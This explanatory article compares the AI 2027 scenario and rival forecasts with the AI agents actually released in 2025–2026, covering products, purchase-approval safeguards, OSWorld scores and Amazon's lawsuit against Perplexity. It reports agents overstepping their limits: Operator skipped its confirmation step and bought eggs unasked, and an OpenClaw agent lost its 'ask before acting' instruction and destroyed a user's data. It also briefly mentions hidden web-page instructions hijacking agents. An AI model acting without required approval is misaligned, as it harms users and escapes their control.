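# AI agents in 2025 and 2026: what the scenarios forecast and what was deployed

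## What AI 2027 and other scenarios forecast for agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens, instead of giving one reply to a question as a chatbot does. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, gave a typical list of tasks for agents: shopping, booking travel, organising a calendar, keeping track of someone's finances, and maintaining databases and whole software systems.

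An agent works in a loop. A language model, a program that has learned to predict text, receives the user's goal and a description of the current situation, such as a screenshot or the contents of a file. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain spot or a command to run. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next action, until the task ends or the agent stops to ask the user something. Developers call the software around the model a scaffold, and a better scaffold can make the same model far more useful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, reported in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made up of real software repairs, but 14% to 23% with the scaffold of a product called Devin.

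A personal agent is a product for individuals that runs errands such as shopping, booking and paperwork. It has to work through websites and programs designed for people, so it is usually a computer-use agent, which reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. A browser agent does the same, but only inside a web browser. A coding agent reads, writes, runs and tests software with little step-by-step direction. It works mostly with text files and typed commands, and automatic tests often show within minutes whether a change worked. A hotel booking has no such test, so if a personal agent picks the wrong dates, the first sign may be a charge on the user's card. For this reason, personal agents tend to include a confirmation step, where the agent asks the user to approve the purchase.

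### How AI 2027 came about

Agents of both kinds were on sale by early 2025, and forecasters disagreed about how fast they would improve. The most detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, published on 3 April 2025. Its dated chapters follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses its own AI to speed up AI research and, around the turn of 2028, ends up with systems far beyond human ability. OpenBrain's successive models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on.

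Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, previously worked on governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, specialised in forecasting the supply of AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style but took no credit for the forecast.

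The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would plausibly come next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out how governments and companies might react, informed the text, and more than 100 people commented on it. For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and scores on standard tests. They considered this part, which contains the agent claims, "substantially more grounded" than the chapters on 2027, when AI begins to accelerate its own development and events might, by their guess, run about five times slower or faster.

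The title *AI 2027* caused some confusion about what the team was predicting. In a November 2025 note, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that its medians, the dates by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The median falls after the mode when a forecaster thinks that AGI could easily take much longer but not much less time. At publication, Alexander had written in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the take-off had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, that the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and that readers might treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland gave much the same account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

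It is debatable how far these caveats excuse wrong forecasts about agents. They concern the arrival of AI that can automate research, and AI 2027 gives no separate probability for its claims about shopping assistants in 2025. Alexander's summary was that 2025 and 2026 would bring "gradually improving AI agents", a modest claim that does not depend on a fast take-off.

### The claims for mid-2025

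The first chapter of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 is called "Stumbling Agents". In it, companies advertise computer-use agents as a "personal assistant" that can do tasks like ordering a burrito or adding up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agents check in with the user when needed, such as to confirm a purchase. They are more advanced than Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, but they do not become widely used.

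AI 2027 forecasts greater success for specialised agents. In the scenario, coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes to software on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days". Research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer a question. Both have begun to transform their professions, largely out of public view. Yet agents in general are unreliable, and social media fills up with stories of tasks they bungled in funny ways. The better agents are expensive, and the best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies still find ways to use them.

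None of these sentences contains a measure of reliability or a number of users. The measurable claims are in the footnotes:

- On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a real computer desktop, the agents of mid-2025 would score 65%. The authors gave 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert human as comparisons.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of the software repairs in SWE-bench, they would score 85%. The authors expected coding agents to move towards working like Devin.
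- The prices that they had in mind were OpenAI's Pro plan at $200 a month and Devin at $500 a month. They added that the price of any fixed level of ability was falling, by about 50 times a year on an estimate from the research group Epoch.
- At first most people would be reluctant to let an agent buy things without oversight. Automatic approval of small purchases would become normal "over the next few years", as agents became more reliable.

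The last of these makes the confirmation step temporary. Its removal depends on reliability and trust, with no fixed date.

The 85% figure was close to the existing trend, though it looks bold beside the best scores of April 2025. A commenter on the July 2025 post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* listed the single-attempt scores of Anthropic's successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025. A straight line from the first score to the last rises about 3.6 points a month and reaches 84% at the end of August 2025. The OSWorld forecast required a faster rise, from 38% to 65% in five months, or more than 5 points a month.

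For a while it was unclear whether the end of August was the right deadline. The July post found the scores well short of both targets when, on any ordinary reading, "mid-2025" had arrived. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that the metrics referred to the end of each period. With the year divided into three parts, "mid 2025" meant the end of August. The date panel beside the chapter is consistent with this, since it starts at August 2025. The co-author conceded that nobody had made the end-of-period rule explicit and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading. By the same rule, "early 2026" ends with April 2026 and "late 2026" with December.

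### The claims for 2026

In AI 2027's chapter on early 2026, OpenBrain publicly releases Agent-1 in response to competitors that have matched Agent-0. The scenario describes the new model as "more capable and reliable" but again gives no number for reliability. The footnote to that phrase covers only how often OpenBrain releases models.

In AI 2027, Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language, and it solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. It is bad at "even simple long-horizon tasks", which require many connected steps, such as beating a video game it has not played before. AI 2027 argues that this weakness matters less than it seems because a day's work usually divides into smaller chunks. It compares the model to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and people who are good at managing it automate the routine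 parts of their jobs.

In a footnote, AI 2027 forecasts that Agent-1 will score 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. It equates the score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with a top professional team on problems that take such teams four hours. The score on RE-Bench, which tests well-defined AI research engineering, matches top experts given eight hours. AI 2027 is slightly inconsistent about OSWorld. It equates 80% with a skilled but non-expert human here, but its footnote for mid-2025 puts the same human at 70%. Agent-1 would therefore be better than that human at operating a computer by the earlier figure, but only equal by the later one.

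AI 2027 forecasts the release of Agent-1-mini in late 2026, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 and easier to adapt to particular uses. If prices for a fixed level of ability fall by a factor of 50 a year, the rate given in an earlier footnote, they fall tenfold in about seven months, roughly the gap between the two releases. The forecast therefore continues the old price trend, provided that Agent-1-mini is about as able as Agent-1, which AI 2027 does not specify. The scenario associates the release with turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers, since AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, and with high pay for people who can manage and check teams of AIs.

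### What was already true in April 2025

Several of AI 2027's claims for mid-2025 described products that people could already buy. A public tracker of the scenario's predictions, posted in May 2025, gave it "100% accuracy" up to that point. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* objected that the claims behind this score were obvious, very general, or already true of Operator and Devin before the scenario appeared. The table sorts the claims by these objections.

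| Claim for mid-2025 | Where it stands | True on 3 April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sell computer-use agents as assistants | Main text | Yes, in early form: Operator |
| The agent asks the user to confirm purchases | Main text | Yes: Operator did |
| Usage is not widespread | Main text | Yes: Operator came only with OpenAI's $200 plan |
| Coding agents take instructions through Slack and change code on their own | Main text | Yes: Devin did |
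| Research agents search for half an hour | Main text | Yes: OpenAI's Deep Research |
| Agents are unreliable in practice | Main text | Yes |
| The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month | Main text, prices in a footnote | Yes: $200 and $500 |
| Many companies fit agents into their work | Main text | Partly; the authors set no threshold |
| 65% on OSWorld | Footnote | No: 38% |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Footnote | No: between 62% and 70% |

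The range in the last row comes from two ways of scoring. The public leaderboard stood at 62% to 65% for agents that get one attempt at each problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model on the test, reached 70.3% with several parallel attempts and a scoring program that picked the best. The authors did not specify which score they meant, so the forecast jump could be about 15 points or more than 20.

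Counting every line equally would give the scenario high marks for 2025 almost whatever happened, and most of the risk of being wrong is in the two footnotes on test scores. The other claims seem slightly riskier than that suggests, because a prediction that something will still be true in five months can fail. If agents had become dependable over the summer of 2025, as some people in the industry roughly expected, "unreliable" and "struggle to get widespread usage" would both have been wrong. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that there is value in working things out in detail and offering specific hypotheses, even when any particular one is unlikely.

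### Rival forecasts

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He used the same method, writing each year conditional on the one before. In the 2022 entry, people dream of assistants that navigate the internet for them. A user would type "Buy me a USB stick" and the assistant would compare options and make the purchase, but the products are not much use yet. In 2023 the hype is "insane", assistants are supposedly just around the corner, and most of the new apps do not work. Some start working in 2024 as the hype fades, but for most tasks nobody can get a system "to do OK all the time". In 2025 AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and the techniques from that work carry over into 2026, when "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" and assistants succeed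 at serious economic tasks.

Of Kokotajlo's two forecasts, the 2021 essay is more definite about when useful assistants arrive. The 2025 scenario has personal agents stumbling in the middle of that year and better models following, but it gives no date for when the errand-running product catches on. Kokotajlo reviewed the 2021 essay with Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk*, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He was pleased with the line about assistants and called 2026 "the year of the AI assistant". He also recalled predicting that 2025 would bring good agents that could use computers and browse the internet. That is a generous reading of the essay, whose 2025 entry is about Diplomacy and whose assistants arrive in the 2026 entry. He admitted that he had been wrong about the training method, since companies trained their agents on coding,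 mathematics and web research problems instead of games.

Aschenbrenner, writing in June 2024, put the turning point later. The only claim he dated to "2025/26" was that models would outpace college graduates, which concerns knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to carry out a task. He expected agents by 2027, when there would be something "like a coworker" in place of a chatbot. He named three obstacles. Models lacked the background on a company that a new employee absorbs in the first month. They could think coherently only for the equivalent of a few minutes, over hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), while a project of several months would need millions. And they could not use a computer as a person does, with email, video calls and shared documents. He thought this last obstacle was the most straightforward to fix, and he pointed to Devin as a very early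 glimpse of the result, though he admitted he did not know how well it worked.

Aschenbrenner's forecast ended with the "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company takes on like a new hire and that works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected that models short of that standard would need a great deal of tedious work to fit into a business. The remote worker might well arrive before businesses had finished that work, so the economic value of agents would come in something of a jump. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, companies find uses for flawed agents from 2025 on. Early adoption by businesses would be evidence for the *AI 2027* forecast on this point and against the stronger version of Aschenbrenner's.

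Company leaders made the earliest and largest claims. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a material difference to what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) dates the post to 6 January. Altman hedged by writing "may" and referring only to the first agents, but a material change in output is a high bar. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, was more specific. In an interview quoted in Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he said that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that January that he thought 2025 would be the year when AI could do what a PhD student or an early-career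 professional can do. The April scenario, *AI 2027*, was more cautious about 2025 than these forecasts.

On 1 January 2025, Marcus predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. AI 2027, published three months later by the AI Futures Project, forecast nearly the same for personal agents, so the events of 2025 could hardly show which forecast was better on that point. The two differ over coding, which AI 2027 expected agents to begin transforming that year, and more deeply over why agents fail. Marcus argued that language models imitate the words people use while doing a task without understanding the task, and that each additional step is another chance to go wrong. He seriously doubted that such models would ever be the right foundation. AI 2027 treated unreliability as a temporary problem that larger models and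 more training would reduce, with visible progress by the spring of 2026.

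## The personal agents that companies released in 2025 and 2026

### How a computer-use agent runs an errand

The AI Futures Project illustrated the personal assistants it forecast for mid-2025 with a simple request, "order me a burrito on DoorDash". DoorDash is an American food delivery service, and a computer-use agent orders from its website by repeatedly taking a screenshot and then acting on it.

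1. The scaffold takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model, together with the user's request and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model outputs one action as a line of text. This might be a click at a point 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top, some words to type, or a scroll.
3. The scaffold turns that line into a mouse or keyboard signal, and the website receives what looks like an ordinary click.
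4. The page changes, the scaffold takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.
5. If the next click would place an order, send a message or do something else that is hard to undo, the agent should stop and show the user what comes next. The user approves, refuses or takes over the browser.

Choosing a restaurant, a burrito, its fillings, an address and a tip can take a few dozen cycles. The model receives only what is on the screen, so it can't take account of a service charge further down the page until it scrolls. It also has to judge from the picture whether its last click worked. If it clicks the neighbouring menu item by mistake, a normal page loads with the wrong burrito on it, and nothing in the cycle flags the error. Some browser agents also read the page's underlying code, where buttons and links have names, and this makes misplaced clicks rarer.

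Companies run the browser in different places. Operator used one on OpenAI's servers. Perplexity, an AI search company, put its agent, the Assistant, inside Comet, a browser that people install on their own computers. According to a US appeals court ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site. A browser on the user's computer is usually already logged in to their email and shops, so the agent can start at once, but it also has all the access that the user has. With a remote browser, the user has to log in first or store passwords there.

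The confirmation step is the weakest part of the cycle, because in the early products it depended on the model. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before submitting an order, so a model that misjudged a click could also fail to ask for the confirmation that would have caught the mistake. Operator skipped this step within weeks of its launch. AARP, the American association for older people, recalls that Operator "went rogue" in February 2025 and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist.

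### Agents that connect to a service directly

An agent can order without using the screen if the service offers a programming interface, a set of commands that one program can send to another. To order the burrito this way, the agent would request a list of nearby restaurants, receive it as structured data, and send back an order with the item's number. The agent can't misclick, each command either works or returns an error, and the whole order takes a few exchanges.

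Direct connections also make it easier to limit what an agent can do. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and look for useful things to do when nobody has given them a task. During that time their connections are read-only (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*), so they cannot send messages or change anything. The connection enforces this limit even when the model makes a bad choice. An agent that works through a logged-in browser can press any button the user could, unless somebody builds a limit around it.

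The drawback is that somebody has to build the interface and let the agent use it. Many small shops and public offices haven't done this, but a computer-use agent can at least attempt to use their websites. The interface's owner also controls what the agent receives through it. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart, the largest American retailer, decides which of its products Meta's agent Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. A shopper on an ordinary website also sees the retailer's ranking, but can re-sort it or keep scrolling.

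Most products now use both routes. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, had a visual browser, a text-only browser and connections to services such as Gmail, and the model picked among them. Muse uses both routes to make payments. It can check out directly with the user's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that Muse can enter on checkout pages built for people.

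### The products and who could get them

The table lists the main personal agents by the date on which people outside the company could first use them.

| Date | Product | Company | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | US subscribers to the $200 Pro plan |
| July 2025 | Comet | Perplexity | Subscribers to the top plan; everyone from October 2025 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers |
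| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | A trial group of 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | Mac users; agent mode for paying subscribers only |
| Late 2025 | OpenClaw | Open source | Anyone able to install it |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Max subscribers with a Mac |
| January 2026 | Auto browse in Chrome | Google | US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans |
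| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | All users, with free accounts limited to the desktop app |
| September 2026 | Muse | Meta | US users, free for most purposes; UK from November |
| September 2026 | Dots | OpenAI | Pro and Business Premium subscribers; Plus from December |

Operator could use almost any public website while the user watched in a window. OpenAI trained it to hand control back to the user for passwords and card details, to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. ChatGPT agent kept these rules. It asked for permission before actions "with real-world consequences", and the user could interrupt it at any time. Plus subscribers were limited to 40 requests a month, and Pro and Team subscribers to 400, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. OpenAI shut Operator down within weeks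 of ChatGPT agent's launch.

The browser agents of 2025 brought the same abilities to the browser, where people already shopped and used email. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet could act on any page the user had open, but it asked for approval before making purchases or sending emails. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude for Chrome, an extension to Google's browser, and began with a small trial group because hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an agent that reads the page. The extension asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from some categories of site, including financial services. OpenAI released a complete browser, Atlas, whose agent mode could not download files or install extensions and worked on banking sites only while the user watched.

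Atlas lasted less than a year. Ars Technica's reviewers had found that its automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, and they repeated the complaint in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) when ChatGPT Work came out that July. OpenAI promised that the new agent could work on a project for hours. On the same day, it announced that it would discontinue Atlas, with a target date of 9 August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

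ChatGPT Work is mostly for office tasks. It can repeat a job on a schedule, start one when an event occurs, or watch for changes through connected apps and a browser. One of OpenAI's examples is updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*). The user sets what the agent may access and when it needs approval, whereas OpenAI set Operator's rules, which were the same for everyone.

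Anthropic and Google had released their agents of this generation in January. Claude Cowork reads, sorts and writes files in folders that the user selects, and asks before making significant changes. Google's auto browse does chores in Chrome, such as comparing hotels or filling in forms, and asks for confirmation before buying something or posting on social media.

OpenClaw is the best known of the open-source agents. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote it. People run it on their own machines, connect it to a model of their choice and send it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. The owner, rather than a company, has to decide which actions it must ask permission for. It was popular with developers but had yet to catch on widely by autumn 2026, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*.

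Meta launched Muse for the general public on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It has its own computer and browser in Meta's cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to them when something changes or when it needs approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives booking travel, selling a car for more and getting a bill lowered as examples of its work. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a separate program on the same machine, the Sentinel, allows it.

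Three weeks later OpenAI launched Dots, agents that also have their own cloud computers. Users can open a Dot's computer at any time to see its work, and with permission a Dot can also use its owner's laptop. Any action that could affect a user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check called auto-review. In one early test, a Dot found that its owner had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval to send it. OpenAI still tells users to review important work because the agents make mistakes.

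### The burrito advertisement

*AI 2027* gave ordering a burrito on DoorDash as an example of what personal agents would do. This was hardly a forecast, because OpenAI had launched Operator ten weeks before the scenario appeared and had named DoorDash among the companies it was working with.

ChatGPT agent, launched in July, closely fits both that errand and the scenario's other example, a spreadsheet of expenses. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested that users ask it to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four", brief them on upcoming client meetings, or analyse three competitors and make a slide deck. The company also promoted its ability to edit spreadsheets. The demonstrations involved tuxedos and luxury hotels rather than burritos, but the errands were of the same kind. They also match the hotel bookings that OpenAI's product chief had promised for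 2025.

The scenario was less accurate about the label "personal assistant". OpenAI called its 2025 product an agent and presented it as a bridge between research and action. The assistant label became prominent in late 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, described Dots as "proactive personal assistants".

By then the advertised errands had also changed. OpenAI's examples for Dots include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and noticing that the price of a television bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300 and preparing a refund request for the user to approve. The agent monitors accounts and raises these matters without being prompted, which requires standing access to the user's email and purchases. The scenario did not forecast this change. Its 2025 chapter describes agents that wait for instructions, and its 2026 chapters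 are about OpenBrain's models and have little on household errands.

People describe using agents for more mundane errands than those shown in demonstrations. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco interviewed in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, has an agent called Fo, made by Wajo, return her online purchases. Roszak got $250 back on items that would otherwise have stayed in a drawer, and saved about 40 minutes on an appointment with the electric company. One customer's experience is weak evidence about agents in general, but returns and phone queues are a plausible first market because the tasks are tedious, mistakes do little harm, and many people would otherwise not do them.

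### Who approves the purchase

The *AI 2027* footnote on unsupervised purchases forecast reluctance at first, then automatic approval of small purchases within a few years. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported such reluctance when Muse launched, with most consumers saying they did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data*, is also wary. He would like an agent to handle administrative work but will not give Muse or Dots access to his email or bank details, because criminals could exploit the agents or the agents could exceed their instructions.

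Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in the same month, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, so these attitudes do not show that people refuse to use shopping agents. Many people seem willing to let an agent find the product and fill the basket as long as they confirm the purchase themselves.

Meta's Muse requires a separate approval for every purchase, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). In Stripe's part of the system, the user approves the total in the chat, and the single-use card is valid only for that purchase. Muse never sees the user's real card details, so even a badly confused agent could not go on to spend the rest of the account. This is a much firmer safeguard than Operator's, which relied on the model to recognise when it was making a purchase.

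A limit on one approved transaction is different from the allowance in the footnote, which would let the agent spend, say, $20 without asking. The technology for an allowance exists. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard from September 2025, lets a user sign an instruction in advance with a price limit and other conditions, so that the agent can buy while the user is away. Google's own shopping feature of that November let people set a target price for an item, but it still needed their approval before buying.

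Automatic approval has made more progress with actions that cost no money. Users of Muse can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, and the Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or passes it to the user. Meta executives told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) that people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex, which undermines the safeguard. Muse therefore proceeds with low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised and asks about sensitive ones. Auto-review in Dots also automatically checks risky actions before they run.

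An agent that asks for confirmation less often is safe only if its remaining checks work. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, lost data to an OpenClaw agent in early 2026. Yue had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long session. An instruction in the conversation is a weak way to require confirmation. A separate program such as the Sentinel should be more reliable because it does not depend on the agent's memory.

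The first half of the footnote has held up. The second half has not come true for the largest consumer product, which requires the same approval for a $3 purchase as for a $300 one, but the forecast was for "the next few years", which aren't over. Companies have also found a way to reduce the cost of an agent's mistakes before it becomes reliable. Link covers eligible Muse purchases for loss, damage and returns. If people can return a wrong item for free, they may let an agent buy things unsupervised even though it still gets some orders wrong.

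### Shops that keep agents out

The buyer has to trust the agent, and the shop also has to accept it. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a writer who had bought cinema tickets with ChatGPT agent reported that it could do nothing on Amazon when asked to buy dental chews for a puppy.

Amazon had been closing its site to outside AI for months, partly through robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the automated visitors it does not want. In November 2025 it added two more OpenAI programs to the list, including the one that fetches live web pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Walmart and eBay had made no such changes when PPC Land published *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*. Amazon has more to lose than most because it earned $68.6 billion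 from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, and sponsored listings are less useful when an agent goes straight to a particular product. Amazon also has its own shopping tools to protect, including a chatbot named Rufus and "Buy for Me", an experimental agent described in PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

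A block of this kind works only if the visitor identifies itself. Browsers do this by sending websites a user-agent string, a short label that names the software. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In Amazon's systems, the Assistant's clicks looked much like those of the customer whose account it was using.

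Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that forbids unauthorised access to computers. The dispute was about whether the Assistant needed Amazon's permission to enter password-protected accounts when the customers who held them had already given theirs.

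On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation whether or not the customers had agreed, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put it on hold about a week later, on the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

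The appeals court then threw out the injunction on 4 August, in the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the anti-hacking law. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that customers "access" Amazon's computers using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity itself does not. The judges also thought an injunction would burden Perplexity and hold back a new technology.

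The judges limited the decision to the facts before them and set no general rule on AI agents or on liability under other laws, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* noted. Those facts include the cycle of screenshots and instructions, a browser on the customer's own computer, and a customer directing the work. Muse and Dots browse from computers in the cloud and keep working after the user has closed the app, so a court might not treat their visits as the customer's own. The ruling also does not require Amazon to admit agents. Since 4 March 2026, Amazon's terms have required agents to identify themselves, which makes those that comply easy to block.

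Other retailers have chosen to connect with agents directly. In October 2026, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would soon be able to complete purchases at online stores that run on Shopify, as many independent shops do. For now, what a personal agent can buy depends on such agreements as well as on how well it can operate a website, so even a perfectly reliable agent that its owner trusts completely could still be unable to buy a product.

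## Skill at operating a computer, measured by OSWorld

AI 2027 used OSWorld scores to measure how well agents operate a computer. It forecast 65% by the end of August 2025 and 80%, for Agent-1, by the end of April 2026.

### How the test works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the 369 tasks in *OSWorld* from forum questions, tutorials and situations they thought up. Eight need a Google Drive account and often fail to load. The maintainers allow testers to leave these out (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld* project page), so most scores cover 361 tasks.

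Each task runs on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. The relevant files and programs are often already open, as they would be when a person asks for help halfway through a job. The agent repeatedly observes the screen and acts, using screenshots, a text list of what is on the screen, or both. The run ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps.

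In one OSWorld task, the user has downloaded an episode of *Friends* to practise listening, and wants the subtitles removed from the video and saved as a separate file in the same folder. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V placed a terminal, a window for typed commands, beside the video player. It then ran a video-editing command twice, once to remove the subtitles from the video and once to save them as a file. When an agent finishes, OSWorld retrieves the relevant files or settings, and a script checks whether they are correct. Because the script checks only the result, an agent that reached the same result by clicking through menus would have got the same mark.

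Most OSWorld tasks are short. A review by Epoch AI found that the median task takes six actions, such as clicks and text entries. A typical example is filling the background of an image with green. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104.

About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because they ask for a feature that the program lacks. The agent gets credit for these only if it recognises that they are impossible. An agent that gave up on every task would therefore score about 8%, compared with 12% for the best agent of April 2024.

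Human testers completed about 72% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. They were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Xie and colleagues report that the testers completed 85% of the tasks that people finish within a minute, but only half of those that take more than three minutes. Someone who used these programs every day would probably score well above this baseline.

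### Scores against the forecast

XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, and nearly all later scores come from it. The table marks each score's version. Most of the entries for the corrected version come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official list of verified results.

| Date | Agent | Score | Version | Attempts per task |
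|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 38% | Original | One |
| Mid-July 2025 | Best published result | 45.2% | Original | Not stated |
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Corrected | One |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Corrected | One |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Corrected | Best of ten |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | Corrected | One |
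| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Corrected | One |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Corrected | One |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Corrected | One |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Corrected | One |

Agents missed the forecast of 65% for August 2025. The best verified score at the end of that month was about four points lower, set by CoACT-1, a scaffold from Salesforce and two American universities. Agents reached 65% on 4 October if best-of-ten results count, and on 11 December if they do not.

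The 80% forecast narrowly came true on the corrected version, with ten days to spare. Holo3's 80.4% is the average of two runs that differed by more than 0.4 points. Holo3 is also a specialised model from H Company, a French developer, whereas Agent-1 was supposed to be a general-purpose model from the leading company. The first general-purpose model on the leaderboard to pass 80% using only the screen, mouse and keyboard was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July 2026. The true date may be somewhat earlier, because the leaderboard can lag behind releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, appeared there a month after its release.

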